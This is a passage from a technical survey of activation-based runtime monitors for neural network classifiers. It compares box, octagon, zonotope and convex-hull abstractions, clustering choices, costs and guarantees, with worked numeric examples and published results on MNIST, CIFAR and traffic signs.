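A designer can check for overlaps before deployment. Two boxes overlap only if their intervals overlap for every neuron. If none of a class's correct boxes overlaps any of its incorrect boxes, the monitor can never return "uncertain" for that class. With k₁ correct boxes, k₂ incorrect boxes and d neurons, the check takes about k₁ × k₂ × d steps.

Boxes can overlap because they are too coarse, or because the network itself mixes up correct and incorrect inputs at the watched layer. A smaller τ can fix coarse boxes, but no reasonable set of boxes will separate vectors that really are mixed. The version of the work in Katsaros and Nenzi's volume has a rough test to tell these cases apart. The designer first makes sure that the clusters are fine, for example with a τ of 0.05 or 0.01. For each pair of overlapping boxes, the designer then works out what share of each cluster's vectors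 lies in the overlap. If both shares are small, say below 10%, the boxes are probably too coarse. Otherwise the designer looks at the nearest neighbours of the vectors in the overlap. If more than, say, 5% of these vectors have neighbours mostly of the opposite kind, the network has probably mixed them up. The percentages are only suggestions.

A very accurate network makes few mistakes from which to build the incorrect boxes. The digit classifier that Wu and colleagues used got at least 99% of the 60,000 training images right, which left at most about 600 mistakes for the incorrect boxes of all ten classes. A new kind of mistake may well fall outside all of these boxes.

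### The effect of τ on 480 digit monitors

Wu and colleagues built 480 monitors, one for each combination of twelve values of τ between 1 and 0.01, the ten digits, and the network's last four layers. Building them took about 41 minutes on a laptop, and testing them on their mixture of digits and clothing took less than a minute and a half.

At the output layer, the number of correct acceptances hardly changed until τ was very small, in most cases below 0.1. Above that point, the designer could lower τ to shrink the boxes and greatly reduce the number of wrong inputs the monitor accepted, which was high at coarser settings. The value of 0.07 that Henzinger and colleagues used for digits is close to the point where correct acceptances begin to fall.

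The number of dimensions probably partly explains why only small values of τ matter. If feature vectors form a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, splitting it into two clusters removes about 0.64/d of the inertia. This is 64% in one dimension, about 6% in the ten dimensions of a digit classifier's output layer, and 1.6% in a layer of 40 neurons. With a τ of 0.1, the ten-dimensional cloud therefore stays in one box. Real feature vectors tend to vary more in some directions than others, so their first splits remove a larger share of the inertia.

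"Uncertain" verdicts were rare for the digits, and a small τ could usually eliminate all or nearly all of them. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the network separates the classes well, but acknowledge that it can also happen because the boxes have become too small to be useful. They saw many more "uncertain" verdicts in further tests on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a small τ could remove these too.

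Their way of counting these verdicts slightly favors the monitor. When they compute recall, the share of inputs needing rejection that the monitor rejects, they count "uncertain" as a miss. But when they compute precision, the share of rejections that are right, they ignore "uncertain" verdicts on good inputs. A monitor that was unsure about many good digits could therefore still have high precision, even though someone would have to deal with all of those digits.

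### A separate τ for each class

The effect of τ varied by digit. The 2021 version lists 3, 5, 6 and 9 as digits where τ made no difference, while the version in Katsaros and Nenzi's volume mentions only 9. Either way, a single τ for all classes will be too coarse for some and needlessly fine for others. Wu and colleagues recommend choosing τ separately for each class and layer, and perhaps also for the correct and incorrect boxes of the same class.

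They found that choosing τ separately for each class could always give a higher F1 score than using the same τ for every class. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are. The result is less impressive than it sounds because giving every class the same τ is one of the possible combinations, so the best combination can't be worse than the best shared value on the data used to choose it. They seem to have chosen the values on the same test images they used for the comparison. A fairer test would choose τ on one set of digit and clothing images and measure F1 on another, preferably with a different kind of OOD input.

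Clustering coverage and the overlap between correct and incorrect boxes need only the training data, so they are useful when designers lack good examples of the inputs the monitor will need to reject. Wu and colleagues suggest lowering τ until most of the empty space and the "uncertain" verdicts are gone, and then checking how acceptances change. This second step requires some examples of bad inputs. If lowering τ further catches more bad inputs but also rejects more good ones, boxes can no longer separate the two, and the designer needs a different shape or a better network.

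The best layer also varied. For digits it was usually the output layer, but for clothing the fourth layer from the end outperformed the last three in most cases. Wu and colleagues know of no general rule that predicts which layer will be best.

### Other ways to form the clusters

Yahiaoui and colleagues dropped τ and instead gave each class √n clusters, rounded down, where n is the number of its training images left after any filtering. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, which gives 70 clusters averaging about 71 images. CIFAR-100 has 500 per class, which gives 22 clusters averaging about 23. Both the number of clusters and their average size grow with n, so the boxes become finer without each being built from fewer images. Under the τ rule, finer boxes can be built from fewer images each, as in the five-vector example.

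They also used different features for the clustering and the boxes. This works because building the boxes requires only a list of which images belong to each cluster. The minimum and maximum of any feature can then be computed over each cluster, and every training image will still lie in its own cluster's box. The clustering can therefore use a representation in which distances are meaningful, while the boxes cover many more features.

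For fully connected networks, they cluster on/off patterns by Hamming distance. Cheng and colleagues' monitor used the same patterns and distance. The aim is to group inputs that the network processes in a similar way, because the whole network is a linear function plus a constant once the on/off state of every ReLU neuron is fixed. If a box's intervals include both positive and negative values for b neurons, the box can contain up to 2ᵇ combinations of on and off, or eight for three neurons. Clustering similar patterns keeps b small.

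Image networks usually have convolutional layers, which compute each feature at many positions in the image. The grid of values for one feature is called a channel. For these networks, Yahiaoui and colleagues cluster on the fraction of positions at which each channel is positive, and measure distance by adding up the absolute differences between these fractions. The boxes cover the fractions, the minimum and maximum of each channel, and the values of the penultimate layer.

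The choice of clustering feature mattered little. The comparison covered the fractions, the minima, the maxima and the penultimate layer, using a graded score to measure AUROC. On CIFAR-10, AUROC stayed within half a percentage point. On CIFAR-100, the fractions were best for *far-OOD* inputs, which come from very different datasets such as digits and textures, with 0.880 against 0.867 for the penultimate layer. But they were worst for *near-OOD* inputs, which are photographs of other objects, with 0.775 against 0.788. The fractions are therefore a reasonable default, but they are not always better.

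The clustering algorithm had a clearer effect. The default method replaces k-means with hierarchical clustering, which starts with every image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The distance between two clusters can be the distance between their closest members (*single linkage*), their farthest members (*complete linkage*) or the average over all pairs (*average linkage*). For example, with clusters {0, 1, 2, 3}, {4} and {5.5} on a line, single linkage merges 4 with the first cluster, because 3 is only 1 away. Complete linkage merges 4 with 5.5, because 5.5 is 1.5 away, while the farthest member of the first cluster, 0, is 4 away.

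Single linkage therefore tends to build long chains, which boxes fit poorly. For example, one box around ten evenly spaced vectors on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (9, 9) has an area of 81. Splitting off one vector at the end reduces the total area to 64, while splitting the vectors into two halves reduces it to 32. Complete linkage avoids long clusters and is more likely to split the vectors in half.

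The results mostly fit this explanation. Yahiaoui and colleagues found that AUROC barely changed with the number of clusters under single linkage. Complete linkage was the most sensitive to the number of clusters and gave the best far-OOD detection, with average linkage typically in between. K-means did worse than complete linkage, which they attribute to the curse of dimensionality. They didn't test this separately, and k-means also has a different objective from complete linkage. It minimises the average squared distance from the cluster centre, whereas the size of a box depends on its most extreme members.

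Hierarchical clustering needs the distances between all pairs of vectors, about 12.5 million for a class with 5,000 images. This is manageable because the method clusters each class separately. On CIFAR-100, clustering took 14 seconds, compared with 46 seconds to run the network on the training images.

### Why more clusters helped in one case and hurt in another

With complete linkage, adding clusters improved both near-OOD and far-OOD detection on CIFAR-10, but slightly worsened near-OOD detection on CIFAR-100. Yahiaoui and colleagues point to CIFAR-100's smaller number of images per class. The minimum and maximum of a small cluster depend heavily on which images it contains.

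If n values and one new value come independently from the same continuous distribution, each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the lowest, and likewise the highest. The new value therefore falls outside the range of the others with probability 2/(n + 1). For each neuron in the box, that is 2.8% with a cluster of 71 images and 8.3% with a cluster of 23. The clusters aren't random samples, so these figures are only a guide. Ordinary images of a class with small clusters will violate more of the box's intervals. This may not matter for a picture of a digit, which probably violates far more of them, but it can hide the smaller difference between an ordinary image and a photograph of a similar object.

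This explanation is plausible, and the traffic-sign experiments of Henzinger and colleagues support it, since a shortage of images per class also led to coarser clusters there. But CIFAR-100 also has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, and many of them resemble each other. Repeating the experiment on CIFAR-10 with only 500 images per class would show how much of the difference comes from the amount of data.

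### One vector per cluster

As τ approaches 0, every distinct feature vector gets its own cluster, and each box shrinks to a single point. The monitor then accepts only exact copies of training vectors, so it has almost no misses but rejects nearly every legitimate new input. Wu and colleagues call such abstractions "pointless". Clustering coverage is at or near its lowest here, and "uncertain" verdicts disappear unless a correct and an incorrect input produced the same vector. Choosing τ only to minimise clustering coverage and "uncertain" verdicts would therefore produce a useless monitor.

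Enlarging the boxes can make the monitor usable, but only with a fixed margin, because widening a box by 10% of its width does nothing if the width is 0. With a fixed margin of 0.05, the monitor accepts a new vector if some training vector of the predicted class is within 0.05 of it on every neuron. This is a nearest-neighbour test that has to store every training vector, so it loses the main advantage of boxes, which is that they summarise many vectors with a few numbers.

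Yahiaoui and colleagues place boxes between two extremes, nearest-neighbour detectors and methods that fit a single Gaussian-like shape per class. Their near-OOD results for CIFAR-100 suggest that very local methods can still work well. A nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 0.802, compared with 0.796 for boxes on the penultimate layer alone. The detector measures distances to stored vectors and has no minimum or maximum to estimate, so it avoids the problem that small clusters cause for boxes.

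## What do octagons, zonotopes and convex hulls gain over boxes, and what does checking them cost?

A box checks each neuron separately, so it can't capture that two neurons rise and fall together. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this in their 2023 tutorial with two correlated neurons and an OOD input whose value on each neuron is ordinary, but whose combination of values is far from the training data. Clustering the training vectors into smaller boxes excludes some of these combinations, but each smaller box has the same weakness. Octagons, zonotopes and convex hulls capture relations between neurons, so they can fit the training vectors more tightly. They require anything from some extra memory to solving an optimisation problem for every new input.

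### Four points and four shapes

Suppose a class has the four training vectors (0, 0), (1, 1.1), (2, 1.9) and (3, 3) in a layer with two neurons. The two neurons have nearly the same value in each vector, so the points lie close to the diagonal.

A box bounds each neuron's value, lᵢ ≤ vᵢ ≤ uᵢ. In this example, both neurons range from 0 to 3, so the box is a square of area 9, and nearly all of it is empty.

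An octagon adds bounds on the sum and the difference of every pair of neurons:

pᵢⱼ ≤ vᵢ + vⱼ ≤ qᵢⱼ and rᵢⱼ ≤ vᵢ − vⱼ ≤ sᵢⱼ.

The differences v₁ − v₂ of the four vectors are 0, −0.1, 0.1 and 0, so the octagon is the strip of the square where the difference lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The bounds on the sum, 0 and 6, don't cut off anything more. The strip leaves out two triangles with legs of 2.9, so its area is 9 − 2.9² = 0.59.

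The convex hull of the training vectors w₁, …, wₘ contains all their weighted averages:

{λ₁w₁ + … + λₘwₘ : λⱼ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λₘ = 1}.

In the example it is a thin parallelogram with the four vectors as its corners and an area of 0.3.

A zonotope has a centre c and generators g₁, …, gₚ, and contains

{c + a₁g₁ + … + aₚgₚ : −1 ≤ aᵢ ≤ 1}.

The parallelogram is also a zonotope, with centre (1.5, 1.5) and generators (1, 0.95) and (0.5, 0.55). Setting both coefficients to 1 gives the corner (3, 3), setting both to −1 gives (0, 0), and setting one to 1 and the other to −1 gives the remaining two corners. The hull of a training set is usually not a zonotope, because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre.

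Now suppose a novel input produces the vector (0.5, 2.5), and an ordinary new image of the class produces (1.5, 1.62).

| Shape | Area | Novel input (0.5, 2.5) | Ordinary image (1.5, 1.62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 9 | accepts | accepts |
| Octagon | 0.59 | rejects | rejects |
| Convex hull, here also a zonotope | 0.3 | rejects | rejects |

The tighter shapes reject the novel input, but they also wrongly reject the ordinary image. The ordinary image's difference is −0.12, which is only 0.02 outside the octagon's bound. It is about 0.03 away from the hull, while the novel input is about 1.36 away, so enlarging the hull by 0.1 in every direction would accept the ordinary image and still reject the novel input. Enlarging the box can't separate the two, because it already contains both. So a richer shape probably works best when it is fitted tightly and then enlarged by a small margin.

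The box, the octagon and the hull all bound weighted sums of neuron values. A box bounds each of the d neurons separately. An octagon also bounds the sum and difference of each of the d(d − 1)/2 pairs, for d² bounds in total. The hull keeps *every* weighted sum within its training range. When the hull rejects an input, there is therefore always a weighted sum outside its training range that a person can check. For the novel input, v₂ − v₁ is 2, but it never exceeded 0.1 in training.

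### What an octagon stores, and what it misses

In program analysis, Miné's *The Octagon Abstract Domain* presents octagons as a compromise between intervals, which are efficient but imprecise, and general polyhedra, whose memory use is in practice exponential in the number of variables. His example is a program that simulates random walks and counts the results in an array with positions from −m to m. Since m is unknown until the program runs, intervals with constant ends can't prove that a position a stays inside the array, but octagons can because they can represent the relations a − m ≤ 0 and −a − m ≤ 0.

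An octagon has 2d² bounds, a lower and an upper one for each of its d² sums. For a layer of 40 neurons, that makes 3,200 bounds, compared with 80 for a box. Miné stores an octagon's bounds in a 2d × 2d matrix, in which every bound on a pair appears twice. Fitting an octagon to m vectors takes time proportional to md², and a membership check takes time proportional to d². Program analysis also needs a step proportional to d³ to derive the tightest bounds implied by the others. A monitor can skip this step because each of its bounds is attained by some training vector and so cannot be tighter.

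Octagons capture only relations in which the two neurons have equal weight. If one neuron ranges from 0 to 10 and another always has a tenth of its value, the training vectors lie on a line from (0, 0) to (10, 1). The convex hull is just that line, but the box has an area of 10 and the octagon an area of 9. Dividing each neuron's values by their range before fitting fixes this case.

An octagon also misses relations among three or more neurons. Suppose the training vectors for three neurons are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), so exactly two neurons are on in each. The vector (1, 1, 1) satisfies every bound on single neurons and pairs, so the octagon accepts it. The hull rejects it because the three values add up to 2 in every training vector.

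A partial octagon can need much less computation than a full one. For the Audi network, Cheng and colleagues added bounds only for the differences between neighbouring neurons. This adds 2(d − 1) numbers, so the computation stays proportional to d, and standard software can compute the differences on a GPU. In the four-point example, the partial octagon equals the full one. In a fully connected layer, however, the order of the neurons is arbitrary, so two strongly related neurons may well not be neighbours. Picking the most strongly correlated pairs in the training data would make more sense.

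The Audi team's network has no classes, so they used a single set of bounds. With bounds taken from the training data, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, provided the monitor raises no warning. They couldn't prove that it never suggests going straight on such a road, and suspected that the cause was the network itself.

### Zonotopes in verification and in monitoring

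*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as a list of formulas with shared generators. For the parallelogram above, the formulas are

v₁ = 1.5 + a₁ + 0.5a₂

v₂ = 1.5 + 0.95a₁ + 0.55a₂.

Both neurons depend on the same a₁ and a₂, so they rise and fall together. Each neuron's range is also easy to find by adding up the absolute values of its coefficients. For both neurons it is 1.5 ± 1.5, the same as for the box.

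Zonotopes are popular for proving properties of networks because they pass through a layer's weighted sums without losing precision. A program only has to multiply the centre and each generator by the layer's weights. In an example from *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (2021), two inputs each lie between 0 and 0.5, and a layer computes 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The possible results form a parallelogram with an area of 0.75. Separate intervals for the two results, [0, 1.5] and [−0.5, 0.5], give a box with twice that area.

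ReLU is harder because a zonotope can represent its output exactly only if each neuron is always positive or always negative over the whole set. *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models* (2020) handles the other cases by splitting the zonotope according to the neurons' signs and enclosing each piece in a smaller zonotope.

None of this helps much with monitoring, because a proof starts with a known set of inputs and pushes it through the network, whereas a monitor starts with a finite list of vectors at the watched layer and fits a shape to them. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* combines the two tasks. For each training input, it computes how far a small disturbance at an earlier layer could move the watched neurons, and it can use zonotopes to do this. But the monitor keeps only the resulting lowest and highest value of each neuron, so at runtime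 it is an ordinary box.

### Why there is no tightest zonotope

Fitting a box is easy because the overlap of two boxes is also a box. If two different boxes contain the training vectors, so does their overlap, which means there is exactly one smallest box. The same argument works for octagons but not for zonotopes.

The vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are corners of three different parallelograms, whose fourth corners are (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Each parallelogram has an area of 1, and no smaller zonotope contains all three vectors. Any two of the parallelograms overlap only in the triangle between the vectors, which isn't a zonotope because it has no centre of symmetry.

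Symmetry also reduces precision. In these three vectors, the two neurons are never both on, but the parallelogram with a corner at (1, 1) accepts a vector in which both are fully on. The convex hull is the triangle, which has half the area and rejects that vector.

Even if a designer will accept any zonotope with a small volume, the volume is hard to compute. It is a sum with one term for every choice of d generators, where d is the number of neurons, so 20 generators for 10 neurons already give 184,756 terms. Fixing the generators' directions in advance and minimising the sum of their lengths is easier, because this is a linear program. But the program needs a separate set of coefficients for every training vector, so with 5,000 vectors and 1,024 directions it has more than five million unknowns.

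### Checking a zonotope

To check whether a new vector v lies in a zonotope, the monitor has to solve this problem:

find a₁, …, aₚ

such that c + a₁g₁ + … + aₚgₚ = v

and −1 ≤ aᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

This is a linear program, a problem whose equations and inequalities are all linear. If there are more generators than neurons, many combinations of coefficients can produce the same v, so a solver has to search for one within the limits.

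If the zonotope has exactly d linearly independent generators, only one set of coefficients produces the vector v, so the monitor doesn't need to search for one. The coefficients are G⁻¹(v − c), where G is the matrix with the generators as its columns. The monitor computes G⁻¹ once in advance, and each check takes about d² multiplications. In the four-point example, the vector (0.5, 2.5) has the coefficients −14 and 26, far outside the allowed range. The ordinary image has −0.8 and 1.6, so the zonotope would accept it if the limit on the coefficients rose from 1 to 1.6.

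The simplest zonotope of this kind is a rotated box, whose generators are perpendicular to each other. Once the directions are fixed, the program can easily find the centre and lengths by computing each training vector's position along each direction and recording the minimum and maximum, as for a normal box. A natural choice is the principal components, which are the perpendicular directions in which the data vary most, then second most, and so on. For the four vectors, a box along the diagonal is about 4.24 long and 0.14 wide. Its area is 0.6, almost the same as the octagon's.

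A cluster may have too few vectors to compute its own rotation. In a layer of 512 neurons, 71 vectors vary in at most 70 directions. A box along their principal components has a width of 0 in the other 442 directions and will reject almost every new vector. One fix is to compute a single rotation from the training vectors of all classes and use it for every cluster. This is the ordinary box monitor applied to rotated feature vectors. Rotation doesn't change distances, so k-means can produce the same clusters as it would without rotation.

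### Checking a convex hull

The linear program for a convex hull looks for weights instead of coefficients:

find λ₁, …, λₘ

such that λ₁w₁ + … + λₘwₘ = v,

λ₁ + … + λₘ = 1

and λⱼ ≥ 0 for every j.

For example, (1, 1) lies in the hull of the four vectors, because it is two-thirds of (0, 0) plus one-third of (3, 3). *How much pre-training is enough to discover a good subnetwork?* (2021) uses the same program to test after each round of training whether a target vector lies in the hull of vectors computed from the network. The objective to minimise is arbitrary, since only the existence of a solution matters.

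In two dimensions, a simpler method is to list the edges of the hull and check that v lies on the inner side of each. In higher dimensions, the flat pieces of the hull's surface are called facets, and their number can grow enormously. For example, suppose the set consists of all vectors with one entry of 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere. With two neurons there are four such vectors, and their hull is a square with four edges. With three neurons there are six vectors, and the hull has eight facets. With 512 neurons there are 1,024 vectors and 2⁵¹² facets, a number with 155 digits.

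Even in the ten-dimensional output layer of a digit classifier, the hull of 5,000 vectors can have up to about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ facets. Hulls of real feature vectors may have far fewer facets, but there's no reason to expect a manageable number.

A hull monitor therefore has to store the training vectors themselves. It could drop any vector that lies inside the hull of the others, but a large layer may have almost no such vectors. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that test images fell outside the hull of the training set even in a feature layer with 4,096 dimensions. If new images are outside the hull, most training images are probably outside the hull of the remaining ones too. The finding also implies that a hull without a margin will reject nearly every legitimate input.

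The check is slow as well. A common type of solver usually repeats a step of about md² multiplications a few dozen times. With m = 5,000 vectors and d = 512 neurons, each step takes about 1.3 billion multiplications. ResNet-18, a standard image network with 512 neurons in its penultimate layer, needs only about half a billion to process a small CIFAR image. The monitor can avoid some of this work by checking the box first. The hull lies inside the box, so a vector outside the box needs no linear program. But this shortcut helps only with rejections, and the monitor should accept most inputs to a working system.

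### A memory budget for 512 neurons

The following table compares the costs for a layer of d neurons and a cluster of m vectors. The times are proportional to the amounts shown. Henzinger and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both give the figures for boxes.

| Shape | Numbers stored | Time to build | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 2d | md | d |
| Octagon | 2d² | md² | d² |
| Rotated box | d² + 2d | md² + d³ | d² |
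| Zonotope with p generators | (p + 1)d | depends on the fitting method | linear program with p unknowns |
| Convex hull | md | none | linear program with m unknowns |

For example, the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has 512 neurons, and the dataset has 10 classes with 5,000 training images each. The √n rule from the previous section gives each class 70 clusters of about 71 images. One box needs 1,024 numbers, so the 700 boxes need 716,800. A nearest-neighbour detector or a hull monitor must keep all 50,000 vectors, which takes 25.6 million numbers, about 36 times as many.

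| Monitor | Numbers stored | Memory at 4 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 700 boxes | 716,800 | 2.9 MB |
| 700 boxes with one shared rotation | 978,944 | 3.9 MB |
| 10 octagons, one per class | 5.2 million | 21 MB |
| All 50,000 vectors | 25.6 million | 102 MB |
| 700 boxes, each with its own rotation | 184 million | 737 MB |
| 700 octagons | 367 million | 1.5 GB |

The 700 octagons would take up more than 30 times as much memory as the network, which has about 11 million weights. Each octagon would also be about 14 times as large as the data it summarises, which is 71 vectors of 512 values, or 36,352 numbers. An octagon takes less memory than the vectors in its cluster only if there are more than 2d of them, or 1,024 in this case. Octagons are therefore a poor choice for fine clusters in a large layer.

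Time is less of a problem. Checking the predicted class's 70 boxes takes at most 71,680 comparisons, and checking 70 octagons would take about 37 million, which is much less work than running the network. A shared rotation adds 262,144 multiplications per input, about 0.05% of the half a billion the network performs, and uses about a third more memory than the plain boxes. Of all the alternatives here, it accounts for relations between neurons with the least extra computation and memory, though one rotation for all classes can't match relations that differ from class to class.

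### Balls and octagons on MNIST

Henzinger and colleagues also tried octagons and balls on handwritten digits. A ball contains every vector within a distance r of a centre c, so it needs only d + 1 numbers, and a check takes time proportional to d. The researchers found balls too coarse to be effective, because a ball has the same radius in every dimension while neurons have different ranges. If one neuron ranges from 0 to 10 and another from 0 to 0.1, the ball needs a radius of at least 5. When the first neuron is at the middle of its range, the ball then allows the second a range at least 100 times as wide as in training. Even for the four vectors near the diagonal, where both neurons have the same range, the smallest ball has an area of 14.1, compared with 9 for the box.

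They used the octagons on only the second-to-last layer and compared them with their usual box monitor on four layers. The boxes detected more novel inputs, raised fewer false alarms and were much faster, taking 2 seconds against 121 for the octagons. These seem to be the times for checking the 10,000 test images, since 2 seconds matches the running time they report elsewhere.

The box monitor used three more layers than the octagon monitor, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shape. On the same layer and with the same clusters, boxes could not have beaten octagons on both detections and false alarms, because every octagon lies inside the corresponding box. The octagon therefore rejects everything the box rejects and perhaps more, which gives it at least as many detections and at least as many false alarms. The paper also plots boxes on the octagons' layer, but its written comparison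 is with the four-layer box monitor.

Adding boxes for three more layers worked better than adding bounds on pairs of neurons. The extra layers raised detection above the octagons' level, added fewer false alarms than the pair bounds did, and took less time to check. A set of boxes for all 283 neurons in the four layers has 566 bounds, while one octagon for the 40 neurons of the second-to-last layer has 3,200. The octagons took 60 times as long to run with less than 6 times as many bounds, so the number of bounds can't be the only reason. A more efficient implementation could probably have narrowed the gap.

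The experiment covered one easy dataset and one small network, and the paper doesn't report giving the octagons a margin. As the four-point example shows, a tight shape may need one to avoid false alarms. Rescaling the neurons might also have helped, since unequal ranges weaken octagons as well as balls. The paper concludes only that its results with more precise shapes "were not convincing", which seems fair.

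### Measured running times for boxes

Henzinger and colleagues measured their box monitor on a laptop with four cores, averaging over the different numbers of known classes:

| Dataset | Neurons watched | Clustering | Building the boxes | Checking all test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 283 | 158.8 s | 7.6 s | 2.1 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 602 | 198.1 s | 14.3 s | 4.4 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 826 | 168.1 s | 15.2 s | 5.6 s |
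| Traffic signs | 84 | 6.1 s | 1.3 s | 9.2 s |

Checking took less than a millisecond per image on every dataset. It took longest for the traffic signs, even though the monitor tracked the fewest neurons there. The traffic-sign test set is only about a quarter larger than the others, so much of the time must have gone to something other than comparing values with bounds.

In the 2026 tests by Yahiaoui and colleagues on CIFAR-100, building the monitor took 60 seconds, including less than 0.1 seconds to compute the boxes. On the test data, the network took 4 seconds and the monitor added 0.8 seconds, or 20%. If the test data were the standard 10,000 images, the monitor added 0.08 milliseconds per image. Their monitor computes a graded score, so it has to compare each image with all the boxes of the predicted class and can't stop at the first box that contains it.

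The two sets of measurements come from different computers and networks, so they don't show how much faster box monitors have become. But both suggest that fitting the box takes a small part of the time needed to build a monitor. A designer could spend far longer fitting a better shape without adding much to the total, as long as the runtime check stays fast.

### Published monitors with zonotopes or hulls

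Wu and colleagues considered zonotopes and polyhedra before they settled on boxes. They wanted a shape that took little memory to store and little computation to build and check, and whose coarseness they could easily control. They mention a "preliminary study" of the alternatives but give no figures from it, so readers can't tell whether the other shapes detected more OOD inputs or were too slow.

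Nobody seems to have published a per-class zonotope monitor with test results. Lukina and colleagues list monitors that compare a layer's values with a normal pattern for each class, and boxes are the only geometric shape in their list. Cheng and colleagues' 2023 tutorial covers extensions of box monitors that change the clustering, the number of violations the monitor tolerates or the choice of neurons, but none that replaces the box with a zonotope or a hull.

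At least one published detector, *p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022), uses a convex hull for each class. It looks up a new input's nearest neighbours at every layer and uses statistical tests to decide whether one class is clearly closer than the others. An input can pass these tests even if it is far from all the training data, as long as it is much closer to one class than to the rest. *p-DkNN* therefore also computes the convex hull of the predicted class and rejects the input if its distance from the hull exceeds a threshold γ. Finding this distance requires solving a quadratic program, which minimises ‖v − (λ₁w₁ + … + λₘwₘ)‖ over the same weights as in the membership check.

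They tested the rule on three round clusters of points in the plane, using a small network whose hidden layer had two neurons. They set every detector to accept 96.5% of ordinary points, then tested them on a fourth cluster well beyond the others. A softmax threshold accepted all the points in this cluster, while the hull rule in the new method rejected them all. For another cluster, placed between the three known ones, the hull rule accounted for 47% of the new method's rejections and the statistical tests for the rest. The hull rule rejected no ordinary points, so all the false alarms came from the statistical tests.

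These results are good, but they come from two dimensions, which is a very easy setting for a hull. A thousand training points cover each cluster densely, and the distance to the hull is trivial to compute. Dziedzic and colleagues left the hull rule out of their experiments on real images and didn't give a reason.

*Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) applies hull distances to images, but with a single hull for the whole MNIST training set instead of one per class. The distance from this hull, measured on pixel values, separated most MNIST test images from CIFAR-10 photographs. Digits and colour photographs are easy to tell apart, so per-class hulls on a network's feature vectors still need to be tested on similar classes and compared with boxes on the same layer at the same false alarm rate.

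## What do acceptance and rejection guarantee?

If a box monitor rejects a prediction, the new feature vector is certain to lie outside every box of the predicted class, and if it accepts, the vector is certain to lie inside at least one of them. These guarantees cover only the feature vector, but users want to know whether the input is novel and whether its label is right. Answering those questions takes further assumptions, some of which can't be checked.

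### Two propositions about rejection

Henzinger and colleagues state two propositions about their monitor. The first is that it always accepts the network's prediction for an input that was used to build its boxes. At runtime the network computes the same class and feature vector as before, and that vector lies in its cluster's box. This assumes identical arithmetic. If the deployed network rounds its numbers differently, the feature vector of an input that set one of the box's bounds can fall just outside the box.

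The second proposition concerns a monitor whose abstraction has *converged*, which means that no further input of a known class would enlarge it. Such a monitor accepts every correct prediction, so if it rejects a prediction, the input doesn't belong to the predicted class. This follows from the definition, because if the network classified a new input correctly and its activation vector fell outside the boxes, adding that vector would enlarge them, so they hadn't converged.

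A rejection doesn't prove that an input is novel, even if the monitor has converged. If the network labels a badly written 7 as a 1, the monitor is right to reject it, but the image still shows a known digit. In their 2018 paper on on/off patterns, Cheng and colleagues claim a "sure guarantee" that any pattern their monitor reports as unseen really is unseen, and argue that this makes certification easier. Box monitors have the same property. But the guarantee covers only what the monitor recorded, so a certifier would still need evidence that unseen patterns are related to wrong predictions.

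### Why nobody can confirm convergence

If 10,000 new images of a class all fall inside its boxes, a designer can be 95% confident that the boxes reject less than about 0.03% of such images, but can't conclude that they reject none. A larger sample with no rejections would lower this bound, but not to zero.

Many bounds can never converge, because if a neuron's values have a continuous distribution, there is always some probability that a new value will exceed the largest of finitely many earlier ones. The lower bound of a ReLU neuron is an exception, because it can't fall further once an input has produced a 0. In the toy network, the second class's interval for the first neuron is [0, 0.04]. Its lower end is final, but a new input could raise the upper end.

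The definition also assumes that new data can only enlarge the boxes. This is true if each new vector joins an existing cluster. But if the designer reruns k-means on the larger dataset, a cluster may split in two, and the new boxes may exclude vectors that the old box accepted.

### Which inputs a box accepts

Acceptance doesn't prove that an input belongs to the predicted class. A box contains infinitely many vectors, only finitely many of which come from the training data. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running a second kind of novelty detector in parallel.

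A tighter shape wouldn't always help, because the network can give very different inputs the same feature vector. In the toy network, the training input (0.8, 0.1) and the input (100, −49.5) both have the feature vector (0, 0.3). For the second input, the first neuron's weighted sum is −59.6, which ReLU turns into 0, and the second neuron's is 30 − 29.7 = 0.3. The monitor accepts this input, and so would any monitor that accepts the training input and uses only the values after ReLU.

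Recording the weighted sums *before* ReLU fixes this case. The five training inputs of the second class then give the box [−0.08, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39], which excludes −59.6. The accepted inputs form a small parallelogram with corners at about (0.73, 0.08), (1, 0.15), (0.8, 0.25) and (0.53, 0.18). The line x₂ = x₁/4, where the first neuron switches on, cuts the parallelogram in two.

Yahiaoui and colleagues describe the general case for fully connected ReLU networks. As long as no neuron switches on or off, each side of the box is a linear inequality on the input, and together these define a convex piece with flat sides. When a neuron switches, the inequalities for later layers change, and a new piece begins. There is at most one piece for each on/off combination in the box, so at most 2ⁿ if n neurons have intervals that include both negative and positive values. Many of these combinations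 may never occur. Yahiaoui and colleagues cite evidence that the number of linear regions in typical networks grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, far more slowly than in the worst case.

The bound of 2ⁿ assumes the box covers every neuron in the network. A monitor on a single late layer leaves the earlier neurons free to switch, so its accepted inputs can form many more pieces.

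The pieces must also be bounded to count as *polytopes*, which requires the first layer's weights to have full rank, so that every change to the input changes some neuron. Yahiaoui and colleagues consider this almost always true, because the first layer often has more neurons than the input has numbers. But it can easily be false for images. If a fully connected first layer has 128 neurons and takes a 784-pixel image of a digit as input, there are at least 656 independent ways to change the pixels without changing any neuron. Only the limits on the pixel values then keep the accepted region bounded.

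This description is less exact for the monitor used on photographs, because that monitor divides most groups of features by their length before fitting the boxes, which gives the pieces curved sides.

### How often a box rejects an ordinary input

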